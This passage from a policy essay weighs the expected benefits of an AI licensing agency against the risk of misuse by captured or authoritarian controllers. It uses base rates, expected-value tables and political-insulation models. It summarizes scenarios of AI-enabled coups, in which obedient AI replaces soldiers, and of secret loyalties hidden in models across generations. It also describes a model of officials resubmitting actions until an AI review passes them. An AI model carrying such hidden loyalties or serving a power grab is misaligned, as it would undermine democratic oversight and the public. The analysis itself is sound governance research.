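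*Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing*, published on the opinion site Liberty Nation, calls such ratings partisan. Bright Line Watch itself adjusts some of the experts' forecasts because they have been too pessimistic in the past. The experts also expect democracy to do best if a Democrat wins in 2028 (72) and worst if a Republican endorsed by Trump does (49), which critics could see as further evidence of bias. But the public is less divided than one might expect. In the same survey, 32 percent of both Republicans and Democrats said that the country had unfair elections and weak checks, though they presumably blamed different people.

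The July survey came before Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterms. A stronger check on the president should lower the risk somewhat, at least until 2028.

### How often a government changes, and how often it turns hostile

Ordinary turnover is much easier to predict. Since 1952 the presidency has changed party in 11 of 19 elections. An agency that lasts twenty years will go through five presidential elections. If the presidency keeps changing party at that rate, the founding party has about a 1 percent chance of winning all five, so the agency's founders should assume that the other party will run it at some point.

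A change of party does not by itself make an institution's controller hostile, since a new administration can change an agency's policies without turning it against its purpose. A change of party can also end misuse. Counting every such change as misuse would make any lasting institution look almost certain to be misused eventually.

The analyst needs a separate number for the chance that a given administration, of either party, turns the agency against its purpose. If that chance is 5 percent per presidential term, the chance of it happening at least once in five terms is 23 percent. At 10 percent per term it is 41 percent, and at 20 percent it is 67 percent. The per-term chances are invented, because nobody has counted how many of their inherited powers administrations misuse.

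Some evidence suggests that the quieter past is now a poor guide to this risk. *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (UCLA School of Law, 2026) describes a survey in which federal judges, lawyers and law professors reported politicized law enforcement and executive overreach. Bright Line Watch tracks 37 events that would signal democratic erosion in 2025 and 2026, and 11 had happened by July. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* also struck down removal protections for the leaders of independent agencies, so giving commissioners fixed terms is now a much weaker way for Congress to slow a change of controller.

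A hostile administration can also become an authoritarian one. In many of the democratic declines that V-Dem records, an elected government used lawful powers against its critics for years before the country stopped being a democracy. Adding the two probabilities together therefore counts some futures twice.

### How to tell whether an agency is captured

Critics often call an agency captured because its decisions please the industry or because its staff used to work there. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that this is not enough. They say a critic must state what the public interest requires, in terms that someone else could dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted. The critic must also show that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

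Few accusations of regulatory capture rule out other explanations. An agency may go easy on companies because Congress cut its staff, because its director sincerely believes in light regulation, or because the industry is right on a particular question.

A pattern that looks like capture can have an innocent cause. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a drug regulator that wants to avoid approving bad products and learns about companies from experience. Such a regulator will approve familiar firms' drugs faster even if no firm has captured it. The same could happen at the AI testing agency in the Gottheimer–Lawler bill. If the largest developer's model clears review in a week and a small competitor's takes sixty days, the reviewers may be captured, or they may have tested five of the large developer's earlier models and know what to check.

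A convincing case against that agency would need much more evidence. For example, it might show that outside testers repeatedly found dangers the reviewers had missed in one company's models, and that the reviewers had dropped the relevant tests shortly after the company lobbied them to, without giving a scientific reason. An analyst could check this if the agency kept records of its tests and meetings, but nobody can check it for an agency that does not exist yet.

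There is no yearly rate of capture to use. Counting accusations would overstate it, and counting proven cases would understate it, since companies seldom write down their intentions. Carpenter and Moss's distinction between weak and strong capture makes this gap less serious. Weak capture makes regulation worse but still leaves the public better off than having no regulation, while strong capture leaves the public worse off. Weak capture is probably far more common, and an analyst can treat it like failure by lowering the benefit expected from the agency, so only strong capture needs its own probability of misuse.

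### From a yearly rate to a lifetime

A small yearly risk can become large over an institution's life. Suppose that the chance of an authoritarian successor is 2 percent each year. The institution gets through the first year safely with probability 0.98, through two years with 0.98 × 0.98, and through twenty with 0.98 to the power 20, which is about 0.67. The chance that the successor arrives at some point in the twenty years is what remains:

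1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33, or 33 percent.

If the yearly probability is *p*, the probability over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ. Multiplying 2 percent by 20 gives 40 percent, which is too high because it counts some futures more than once.

The 2 percent rate is only an illustration. It is near the top of the range for the average democracy since 1994, and the historical record of old, rich democracies suggests a far lower rate. The answer depends heavily on the rate and the institution's lifespan.

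| Yearly rate | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 6% | 14% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |

An analyst who is unsure of the rate should apply the formula to each candidate rate and then average the results. Suppose he thinks 0.3 percent and 3.7 percent are equally likely. Over twenty years, those rates give probabilities of about 6 and 53 percent, which average to about 29 percent. Applying the formula once to the average rate of 2 percent gives 33 percent, which is slightly too high.

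The formula gives the chance that a bad controller ever arrives, not the share of the institution's life he spends in charge. At 2 percent a year, and assuming he never leaves, he would control the institution for an average of under four of its twenty years. That average is the better figure for a harm that builds up year by year. For a harm that takes only an afternoon, such as copying a database, the 33 percent chance that he ever arrives matters more.

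### When the risks are connected

The formula assumes that the odds are the same every year and don't depend on what happened in earlier years. There are three reasons to doubt this for AI institutions. The first is that the crisis that makes an institution useful may also bring emergency rule.

An agency with the power to shut down dangerous models might do little for years and then do most of its good in a single month of crisis, such as after an attack on the power grid. In that month the president would probably also be claiming new powers, and judges would be reluctant to stop him. For example, the appeals court that refused to suspend the Pentagon's label on Anthropic cited an active war.

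Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of such a crisis during the agency's life and a 10 percent overall chance of a bad controller. If the two are unrelated, the agency would have a decent controller in 90 percent of crises. But the overall 10 percent could also come from a 30 percent chance in a crisis and a 5 percent chance otherwise. The agency would then have a decent controller in only 70 percent of the crises it was built for, and an analyst who used the overall figure would overrate it.

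A leader can also declare an emergency with little cause. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in 2024 without a war or disaster to justify it. The attempt failed, but it shows that a bad controller can cause a crisis.

Advanced AI could make it easier to seize power, and Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. If AI systems replaced those people and obeyed one leader, that leader would no longer need their consent. A leader might gain this control without announcing it. In one of the report's scenarios, an army in a standoff with a rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which takes priority.

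The authors add two other routes. Someone who controls an AI company could build secret loyalties into its models and use each generation to hide the same loyalty in the next, until some of them run military systems. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, break into networks and plan a takeover. The authors think these dangers extend to established democracies, where coups have been rare.

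Their argument assumes AI that beats the best human experts in the relevant fields and, for the first two routes, institutions that have put it to work. They also say that AI will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and that safeguards such as auditing models for hidden loyalties could make the risk very low. So the argument gives no rate, but it undermines one of the main reasons for trusting the old rates. Kaufman, summarizing research on why rich democracies last, points to resources spread among many people, which makes it hard for a leader to monopolize control. That protection would weaken if the leader stopped needing those people.

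The risk might then start low and rise. If it were 0.3 percent a year for ten years and 3 percent a year for the next ten, the twenty-year total would be 28 percent. Applying the early rate to all twenty years would give 6 percent.

Finally, the institution may help decide who wins power. An agency that controls which AI models the public can use could favor one party's tools before an election, so creating it might change the odds of getting a bad controller. Such institutions are exposed to political interference, as ordinary election bodies are. Issue One's *2026 election health check* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Trump dismissed the three remaining members of the Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems. That left it without commissioners months before the midterms. His party lost both houses anyway, so there is no sign that the dismissals changed the result.

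An analyst should estimate the probability of a bad controller both with and without the institution. If the institution raises that probability from 10 to 12 percent, it is responsible for a two-point increase in the chance of everything such a controller would do, including things unrelated to AI. The institution could also lower the probability. For example, an agency that found secret loyalties in military AI systems might prevent the takeover its critics fear.

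### What no base rate can settle

More data would narrow some of these estimates, but it would not settle which group of countries the United States belongs with. No democracy has yet had AI systems capable of replacing an army, so we can't tell from past cases whether wealth and long experience will still protect democracies that do.

Even if we knew exactly how often countries become authoritarian, we would not know how often their agencies are captured or misused. An authoritarian government might ignore an AI testing office because it has more convenient ways to hurt its opponents. A country can also stay a healthy democracy for fifty years, with no change in its V-Dem score, while an official uses such an office to punish one company.

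## How should a goal's benefit be reduced for expected misuse?

An analyst with even rough probabilities for each kind of controller can combine them with an estimate of how much good or harm each would do. The method is to multiply each controller's probability by the goal's value under that controller, then add up the results. If *p* stands for a probability, *v* for a value and *n* for the number of possible controllers, the formula is

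expected value = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

The probabilities have to add up to 100 percent. Each value compares two worlds with the same person in power, one where the institution exists and one where nobody created it.

Suppose developers need a licensing agency's permission before they can release a powerful AI model, and the agency is worth 10 points under a faithful controller. The numbers in this example are made up, and only their ratios matter, because doubling every value would double the total without changing its sign.

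| Controller | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 75% | 10 | 7.5 |
| Captured | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| Authoritarian successor | 10% | −30 | −3.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 4.8 |

The captured agency still does a little good because the example assumes weak capture. The 3 points in the third row are the expected misuse. The agency is worth creating despite a one in ten chance that somebody will use it to do three times as much harm as the good its founders hoped to do.

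Some people find it hard to accept a law that leaves room for abuse. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2014) defends the idea in *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, drawing on James Madison's argument in the *Federalist Papers*, the essays that argued for ratifying the US Constitution, that any power to do good involves discretion that somebody may abuse. Vermeule concludes that the best amount of abuse is greater than zero, because preventing all of it would mean giving up powers that are worth having. According to a Harvard Law School article on his book, he opposes having lawmakers act as if officials who could abuse a power certainly will. In the table, that approach would mean giving the authoritarian successor a probability of 100 percent. The agency would then be worth −30, even if a faithful controller could do 1,000 points of good with it.

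The table leaves out the hostile administration to keep the arithmetic short, but a real analysis should include it. If 10 percentage points of probability moved from the faithful controller to a hostile administration under which the agency is worth −8, the total would fall from 4.8 to 3.0.

### Why a percentage discount hides the harm

A quicker method is to take 25 percent off the benefit because there is a 25 percent chance that the controller won't be faithful. This gives 7.5 instead of 4.8 because it counts only the first row of the table, which amounts to assuming that the agency does nothing, good or bad, in the other two cases.

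The discount method's error grows as an authoritarian successor becomes more likely. Suppose the chance of an authoritarian successor is 30 percent and the chance of a faithful controller is only 55 percent. The discount method reduces the benefit by 45 percent, to 5.5. The full sum is 5.5 + 0.3 − 9, or −3.2, so the agency is expected to do more harm than good. An analyst who ranks goals by discounted benefit would put this agency above a harmless disclosure law worth 4 and would see no reason to reconsider.

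### Counting only the harm the agency adds

The −30 in the table is probably wrong too, because it should count only the harm a tyrant adds by having the licensing agency. People tend to get a number like that by comparing everything a tyrant would do with the agency to life under a decent government. But the formula's baseline is the same tyrant without the agency, and he would still do plenty of damage.

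One way to estimate the reduction is to list how a leader might misuse the agency and ask how much of each misuse he could carry out without it.

| What the successor does | Harm with the agency | Harm without it | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes companies that oppose him | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Makes chatbots repeat the official line | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Uses unreleased models for his police and army | 8 | 4 | 4 |
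| Total | 30 | 21 | 9 |

In this invented case he could do 21 of the 30 points of harm, or 70 percent, by other means. The agency is responsible for the other 9. The expected value is then 7.5 + 0.3 − 0.9, or 6.9. (Peterson's formal model makes a similar separation, with one term for the danger an autocrat poses without the system and another for what the system adds.)

The correction weakens the case of critics who blame an agency for tyranny in general. It can also weaken the case of the agency's supporters, because they must say exactly which abuses were already possible. The claim that "he'd be terrible anyway" may be true of the first row and much less true of the other two.

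### How likely a bad controller has to be

Probabilities are hard to estimate, so it helps to ask how high one would have to be to change the verdict. Suppose there are only two possible controllers. The good one produces a benefit *B*, the bad one adds a harm *M*, and the bad one's probability is *q*. The goal's expected value is

(1 − *q*) × *B* − *q* × *M*

The goal's expected benefit is zero when *q* = *B* / (*B* + *M*), the break-even probability. If the bad controller is more likely than that, the goal does more harm than good on average.

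With a benefit of 10 and an added harm of 30, the break-even probability of an authoritarian successor is 10/40, or 25 percent. With an added harm of 9, it is 10/19, or about 53 percent. If we include the captured agency and keep its probability at 15 percent, these figures fall to 22 percent and about 46 percent.

At a harm of 30, Bright Line Watch's two figures for an authoritarian United States in 2032, 8 and 35 percent, fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, so people who disagree only about which figure to use would reach opposite verdicts on the agency. At a harm of 9, both figures are below the break-even point, so the choice between them doesn't change the verdict. Working on the estimate of added harm might therefore do more to settle an argument about such an agency than working on the forecast. The comparison is loose, because the survey was about a single year and an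 agency lasts for many.

### Does a hostile government need a new institution?

The 70 percent figure is invented, and some people would put it close to 100. They argue that a hostile government doesn't need a new institution to do harm, because it can misuse existing laws or pass new ones. If they are right, the new institution adds almost no harm, and it hardly matters who will control it.

Existing laws give a president many powers that could be misused. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* lists ways to hurt an AI company without using AI law. The government issues permits for the power plants that data centers need, and it enforces antitrust law. It also buys from the big technology companies that Anthropic relies on for chips and funding, so it could quietly make dropping Anthropic a condition of their contracts. Patel also cites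 the Patriot Act of 2001, which let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency took that as permission to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and did so for years with secret court approval.

Surveillance may not require stretching a law. According to an interview with the policy writer Dean Ball in Persuasion, US agencies can often buy data about Americans from commercial vendors and analyze it, and with AI they no longer need an expert for the analysis. Patel estimates that running all of America's 100 million security cameras through an AI model would cost about $30 billion a year now, and a tenth of that a year later if prices keep falling as they have.

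Judges might not stop a president, at least in a crisis. Vermeule quotes political scientists Terry Moe and William Howell on the "zillions of statutes already on the books." With that many to choose from, a court afraid to block the president can usually find one that seems to authorize what he did.

A hostile government can do harm without a new agency, but an agency could still add to that harm, because abuses differ in how quickly they work and how often they fail. Patel, who lists these other means of abuse, still opposes a large AI regulator. He thinks it would give the government a tool aimed at the thing it will most want to control, and he worries that officials could stretch vague terms. For example, they might call a model trained to refuse illegal orders an "autonomy risk."

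His list of levers suggests that the added harm is low, but his conclusion depends on it being high. Both can be right if they concern different abuses. Permits, antitrust cases and canceled contracts work well for punishing a company but poorly for deciding what its next model may say. An official using them has to threaten the whole business and hope that the company guesses what he wants, while a licensing agency can give the company a list of requirements.

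The argument that a hostile government could pass new laws is weaker, at least while elections still work. Few bills become law, and the public ones attract opponents. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Winter and Bullock recall. A president who faces a Congress run by the other party could not expect to get a censorship agency through it, while an authoritarian who already controls the legislature could create one quickly. So the claim that a hostile government needs no new tools is more accurate for a successor who has already removed the limits on his power than for one who still has to work within them.

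An inherited agency also saves its new controller several things that he would otherwise have to find for himself.

Winter and Bullock say that it takes years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. Suppose that misuse does 5 points of harm a year and that a successor would need two years to build his own agency. If he stays in office for four years, he does 20 points of harm with an inherited agency and 10 without one. If he stays for twenty, he does 100 with it and 90 without. The inherited agency adds 10 points in both cases, but the share of the harm he could have done without it rises from 50 to 90 percent. A share such as 70 percent therefore means little without the total harm. This calculation also assumes that the head start doesn't help him stay in power. If it does, the inherited agency also accounts for some of the harm in later years.

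**Staff.** Persuasion's *We Need an AI Regulator* calls the US government's capacity in this area "woefully deficient," and private AI salaries can be many times what the government pays. A successor who had to build an agency from nothing might struggle to find anyone who could tell whether a company had really changed its model. An existing agency would give him such people, but those who joined to prevent disasters may resign or talk to reporters when he tells them to censor chatbots. Inheriting the staff would therefore help him less than the organization chart suggests, unless software does most of the reviewing.

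The Afghan payroll system was so useful to the people who captured it because nobody can go back and collect last year's records. Records about an AI model go out of date quickly, while records about the people who use it may not, so how much someone gains by taking over an institution's records depends heavily on what its founders chose to collect.

A licensing law could have given the Department of War more legal cover in its dispute with Anthropic. The department won under one old law and lost under another. If a licensing law had let it refuse permission for Claude on broad safety grounds, Anthropic would have had to prove that the stated reason was false, which is much harder than showing that no law applied.

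Censorship can be harder to notice when it is done through an existing agency. Creating a censorship agency takes a bill, hearings and a vote, which all alert the opposition, while changing the conditions for approval at an existing agency may take one meeting, and the companies that attend have good reasons to keep quiet.

Together, these savings make it very likely that a licensing agency would add to the harm a tyrant does, though it would be responsible for far less than all of that harm.

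The agency in the example has a positive expected value whatever share of the harm the successor could do without it. The value is 4.8 if he could do none of the harm and 7.8 if he could do all of it. It stays positive because he has only a 10 percent chance of taking control. The share can decide the result when he is more likely. Suppose his chance is 40 percent and the faithful controller's is 45 percent. The agency's expected value is then negative unless he could do at least 60 percent of the harm without it, so an analyst who can't say whether the share is 40 or 80 percent can't tell whether the value is positive.

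### What the benefit estimate already includes

Existing powers may also reduce the benefit that a new agency adds. If old laws are flexible enough for a bad president to coerce an AI company, a good president could use some of them to stop a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock say that in a real emergency, one might want the government to be able to do quickly exactly what it did or threatened to do to Anthropic. Suppose a faithful government could get 40 percent of the licensing agency's benefit from existing powers, so that the agency adds 6 points instead of 10 under a faithful controller. The expected value then drops from 6.9 to 3.9, and the two-controller break-even probability falls from 53 percent to 40 percent.

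The share of the harm that a bad controller could do under existing laws should usually be set higher than the share of the good that a faithful one could do. A faithful controller respects the limits of those laws and gives up when they don't cover a case, while a bad one may stretch them until a court stops him. But someone who claims both that tyrants need no new tools and that good governments are helpless without them should explain why the gap is so large.

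An estimate of a goal's benefit can already include the risk of misuse. In the Rethink Priorities survey, people who feared a bad successor presumably lowered their answers to account for it. An analyst who takes such an answer as the value under a faithful controller and then subtracts expected misuse counts the same risk twice. In the example, a careful expert who had considered all three controllers would rate the agency at 6.9. If the analyst put 6.9 in the first row of the table in place of 10, the total would fall to about 4.6.

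Evidence from real agencies has a milder version of this problem. Studies of drug or aviation regulators in democracies already reflect lazy directors, industry pressure and some political meddling, but few or no dictators. In the example, the average over only the faithful and captured controllers would be about 8.7 points. The analyst should multiply that by the 90 percent chance of getting one of those two and subtract 0.9 for the authoritarian successor, which gives 6.9 again. Deducting separately for capture would count it twice, because the 8.7 already includes it.

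The question "How good is this agency?" has an answer that doesn't belong in any particular row. The cleanest fix is to ask from the start how much good the agency would do if its head used it for its stated purpose, because that answer belongs in the first row.

### Early benefits and late misuse

The calculation so far ignores how an institution changes over its life. In practice its founders usually control it first, and the chance that a bad controller has taken over grows each year. If the institution also does most of its good early, while AI is new and companies are still learning what can go wrong, most of the benefits come when the controller is most likely to be faithful.

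Suppose the agency lasts twenty years. A faithful controller would do 8 points of good in the first decade and 2 in the second. A bad controller would do 5 points of harm in the first decade and 25 in the second, once the agency knows the industry well and companies can't avoid it. Suppose also that the chance of a bad controller is 4 percent in the first decade and 16 percent in the second, ignoring capture. The expected benefit is 0.96 × 8 − 0.04 × 5, or about 7.5, in the first decade and 0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 25, or about −2.3, in the second, for a total of about 5.2.

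An analyst who used the average probability of 10 percent for the whole period would get 6.0, which is not far off, but would miss that the agency should close after ten years. An agency with a fixed end date would be worth 7.5 in this example. The founders would have to put the date in the original law, since Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes tend to be harder to change than people expect. The example leaves out the risk that the agency might close in a year when somebody needed it.

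The early benefits are not guaranteed either. If it takes three or four years to hire reviewers and build secure laboratories, the founders may do most of the work and then hand over the agency just as it becomes useful. The first controller may also be the one who misuses the agency, a risk that matters for any bill drafted during a dispute between a government and an AI company.

Some analysts would reduce the weight of late harms further by applying a discount rate. At 3 percent a year, a harm twenty years away counts for about 55 percent as much as the same harm today. Discounting makes sense for costs that someone could cover by investing now, but much less sense when a person goes to prison in 2046 for something he asked a chatbot to write, because no investment would compensate him. Uncertainty about whether the agency will still exist by then is a better reason to give late harms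 less weight, but it belongs in the estimated probability of those harms.

### Losses that nobody can reverse

A harm of 30 might be about right for a bad decade that ends in an election, but it is too low if the successor ends free government for good, because the harm then continues for everyone born afterward. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that rules meant to make AI models themselves safe, rather than to govern how people use them, could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society, and that the rules' effects might be impossible to undo.

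The break-even probability shrinks as the added harm grows. With a benefit of 10, it is 9 percent if the added harm is 100, about 1 percent if the harm is 1,000, and 0.1 percent if the harm is 10,000. Nobody can say which of these harm figures describes the permanent loss of free government, yet the verdict on the agency depends almost entirely on which one is used.

If the loss from permanent tyranny is treated as infinite, any goal that raises its chance at all will fail, whatever else the goal achieves. Winter and Bullock discuss a similar argument about technology in general, in which even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. They reply that the benefits of AI may be just as unlimited, since a powerful system in the right hands might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If the possible loss and benefit are both infinite, the formula gives no answer.

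The licensing agency could easily have infinities on both sides, since its supporters want it partly to prevent extinction. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *AI Regulation is Unsafe* describes how this divides people who take AI risk seriously. The commenter thinks those who put the chance of doom at 10 percent used to be natural allies of those who put it above 80 percent, but that the regulation the second group considers sufficient has a significant chance of leading to a totalitarian catastrophe instead.

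Leaving permanent losses out of the points and comparing them directly is more workable. Suppose the agency lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.5 percentage points and raises the chance of permanent dictatorship by 0.1 percentage points. Judged on those two risks alone, the agency is worth having unless permanent dictatorship is more than five times as bad as extinction. People will disagree about that, but they will know what they disagree about, and neither side has to make up a point value for extinction.

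Only the agency's effect on the chance of permanent dictatorship matters. A dictator who would have taken and kept power without the agency adds nothing to the 0.1. The agency could even lower that chance. Vermeule revives Alexander Hamilton's argument that governments too weak for an emergency end up with dictators, because a frightened public lets somebody remove the limits on power. He admits that the modern evidence, mostly from Latin America, is uncertain. *A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of his book in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, is highly skeptical that limits on presidents cause the abuses they are meant to prevent.

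Winter and Bullock make a narrower version of Hamilton's argument about AI. They fear that a government with no experience of the technology might panic and take over its development in a rushed, secretive national project. This scenario seems more plausible than the general claim, since it requires only one panic and a president who already has emergency powers. But it supports having officials who understand AI much more than giving them the power to refuse a license.

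## What do models of political turnover say about inherited institutions?

So far only the controller has varied, while the institution's design has stayed fixed. But people who set up institutions usually know they will lose office one day, and many plan for it. Political scientists have studied those plans since the 1980s. The older models are mostly about a successor who wants to wreck the agency he inherits, while Peterson's model is about a successor who would rather keep it running and use it.

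### Agencies built by people who expect to lose

In 1989 the political scientist Terry Moe blamed much of the inefficiency of American agencies on what he called political uncertainty. An interest group in power can create whatever agency it likes, but it does not own the agency. If its opponents win the next election, they may legally redirect or dismantle the agency. The group therefore uses its time in power to shield the agency from their control, which political scientists call insulation.

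*Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) draws on Moe's work to list several ways a group can insulate its policies from opponents. The group can write a detailed law that leaves officials little discretion. It can staff the agency with professionals, who tend to defend their own autonomy, or place the agency in a friendly part of the government. It can also limit political oversight and give judges a bigger role. Opponents will struggle to repeal any of this because so many people can block a bill in the American system. In a parliamentary system, the next majority could undo it with an ordinary vote, so Moe and Michael Caldwell argued that insulation by statute would not work there.

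Insulating an agency constrains its supporters too, since a law that stops a hostile administrator from weakening a safety test also stops a sympathetic one from replacing the test when it goes out of date. Moe thought winners end up with structures they would never choose on technical grounds. The losers often make these structures worse, since the winners may need their votes. According to adambrown.info's *Moe*, a reader's notes on the 1989 essay, he expected opponents to keep looking for chances to impose structures that hinder the agency. One of his examples is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, where labor unions had to make concessions to business that, in de Figueiredo's summary, ultimately crippled the agency.

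Moe argued from a handful of cases and did not measure how much worse insulated agencies perform. The evidence that they survive is better. The political scientist David Lewis studied US agencies created after 1946 and found that those insulated from the president tended to last longer, though an agency can last for decades while doing its job badly.

### When insulation is worth its cost

Moe's main examples were environmentalists and consumer advocates, who seldom held power and so had good reason to protect what they won. De Figueiredo asked what a group that usually wins would do.

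He modeled politics as a repeated game between two groups, each with a fixed chance of winning every election. The winner carries out its own program and decides whether to scrap its rival's. A group gets 1 point in a period when only its own program exists and nothing when only the rival's does. When both exist, each group gets something in between, say 0.6. Suppose also that each period counts for 10 percent less than the one before.

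If neither group can insulate its program, they may still leave each other's programs alone for fear of retaliation. When the two have equal chances of winning, this truce can hold as long as each gets more than 0.55 from sharing. When one group wins 80 percent of the time, that group needs more than 0.82, because it has little to fear from the other. Uncertainty about the next election makes groups more restrained in this model, whereas Moe expected it to make them more destructive.

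De Figueiredo then let each group insulate its program the first time it won. An insulated program lasts forever but delivers only part of its value. With the same numbers, and a rival that does not insulate, a group should insulate only if the program keeps at least this much of its value:

| Group's chance of winning each election | Value the program must keep |
|---|---|
| 20% | 39% |
| 50% | 67% |
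| 80% | 88% |

The party that usually loses would accept an agency that does 40 percent of its job, because otherwise it would have no agency most of the time. The party that usually wins can rebuild whatever its rival scraps, so it should insulate an agency only when doing so takes away little of the agency's value. American presidential elections since 1952 have been close to the middle row, where it makes sense to give up a quarter of an agency's value to protect it, but not half.

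De Figueiredo offers two historical cases. In 1927 broadcasters and nearly everyone else wanted the government to sort out the overcrowded radio frequencies, and the broadcasters did not fear any future opponent. Congress gave the new Federal Radio Commission wide discretion under a vague duty to serve the public interest, and in 1934 gave its successor, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), much the same. Tariffs were more contested. Republicans controlled both houses in 18 of the 30 Congresses from 1871 to 1931 and Democrats in only 5. Republicans generally raised tariffs without protecting the increases from reversal, and Democrats cut them, but they rose again. When the Democrats returned to power in the 1930s, they moved authority over tariffs from Congress to the president, because presidents of both parties had tended to favor freer trade.

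He chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they are not much of a test of it. The model also can't represent what happened later in either case, because a successor in it can only scrap a program or leave it alone. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened consequences over a monologue by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC took his show off the air for several days. Carr could still invoke the vague duty that had suited the broadcasters of 1927. In the tariff case, the Democrats of 1934 had protected their policy by handing it to the presidency, whose future holders they thought they could predict. Congress went on giving presidents tariff powers, and in 2018 Donald Trump used a law from 1962 to raise tariffs on steel and aluminum.

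### Courts as insurance

Tom Ginsburg applies similar reasoning to courts in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). A party that helps to write a constitution benefits from parliamentary supremacy as long as it keeps winning. If it may lose, it is better off with a court that can strike down what the winner does. Ginsburg calls this political insurance. The drafters accept that the court will sometimes rule against them while they govern, in return for its protection when they are in opposition.

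Tom Ginsburg compared three Asian democracies. In South Korea in 1987, several camps of similar strength negotiated a constitution without knowing who would win the next presidential election, and they created a strong Constitutional Court. In Taiwan, which one party dominated, the court developed more cautiously. In Mongolia, the drafters let parliament reject some of the court's rulings. A comparison of three countries can't rule out other explanations, but Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg later studied constitutions from about 200 countries and also found that electoral competition helped explain which ones adopted judicial review.

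South Korea's Constitutional Court worked as insurance in April 2025, when it removed President Yoon for declaring martial law. Hungary's court did not provide the same protection, because after 2010 the governing party enlarged it and filled the new seats itself. A court that might have restrained a bad controller came under the control of one.

### Insulation after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Fixed terms used to be one of the simplest ways to insulate an American agency. Congress would put a commission in charge and let the president dismiss its members only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935. It overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

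Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. In his reading, executive power includes writing binding rules, judging cases inside the agency and suing private parties in federal court. An agency that licensed or blocked AI models would almost certainly do at least one of these. The Court left open whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers, which could matter a great deal to a testing agency's technical staff.

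The Federal Reserve kept its independence, but founders of an AI agency probably can't get the same treatment by copying its structure. The Congressional Research Service says that the Court upheld the Fed governors' protections because of the Fed's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had not let Governor Lisa Cook argue her case. Texas Standard reports that five justices let her stay while the case continues in the lower courts.

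*Slaughter* removed the insulation from many agencies and left their powers in place. Congress had created these agencies on the assumption that they would have some independence from the White House, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, and the three dissenters all suggested that Congress might never have granted such broad powers otherwise. Gorsuch added that taking the powers back may require enough votes to override a veto, since a president is unlikely to sign away his own authority. De Figueiredo assumes for simplicity that insulation lasts forever, and he says that a limited period gives similar results. It would still make sense to give up less for insulation if a court may remove it and leave the agency's powers in place.

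Congress can still impose procedures. The Congressional Research Service mentions a quorum, a minimum number of members who must be present, and a supermajority rule requiring the consent of at least one member from the minority party. A president who can dismiss members at will may be able to get around both. He can paralyze a commission by emptying its seats, as Trump did with the Election Assistance Commission, or he can dismiss the minority members and let his own appointees vote. To prevent the latter, a supermajority rule would have to count empty seats as votes against.

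Without secure terms, founders will have to rely more on detailed criteria, required steps and records, and Peterson's model casts doubt on those protections.

### A successor who wants to pass the review

Peterson studies governments that use AI to make or check their own decisions, such as those about benefits or permits. A language model's output is uncertain, so officials need a way to defend the decisions they base on it. They therefore add thresholds, standard reasons and records that turn each assessment into "pass" or "flag." An action that passes goes ahead, and a flagged one has to wait, change or stop. Peterson calls the line between the two the alignment surface. (He does not mean alignment in the AI safety sense.)

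Some government actions are plainly legal or illegal, but many are open to argument, and the law never settles every case in advance. A successor who wants to weaken his opponents can draft an order whose legality is debatable and, if it is flagged, change the justification and resubmit it until a version passes.

The model has three stages. First, lawmakers set safeguards, which change slowly. Next, a government under pressure to save money or clear a backlog decides how much AI to adopt. Finally, a successor inherits the result. He is an autocrat with probability δ and a democrat with probability 1 − δ. Three quantities describe what he inherits:

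- **Scale, *x*.** The share of official decisions that go through the AI review.
- **Codification, *s*.** How standardized and repeatable the review is, from 0 to 1.
- **Safeguards, *r*.** Limits on how many versions an official can submit, separation between the people who test an action and those who carry it out, and ways for courts and others to reverse abuses quickly.

Codification increases as AI handles more of an agency's cases. Suppose staff can personally review 5 percent of the cases. If the AI handles a tenth of them, staff can review half of its decisions. If it handles all of them, staff can review one in twenty, so the agency needs firmer rules for the rest.

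An autocrat in the model has two ways to destroy the limits on his power. He can break the law openly and get away with it, which Peterson calls overt abuse. Or he can find harmful actions that pass the review and last long enough to matter. The second way succeeds with probability

1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η*xs*))

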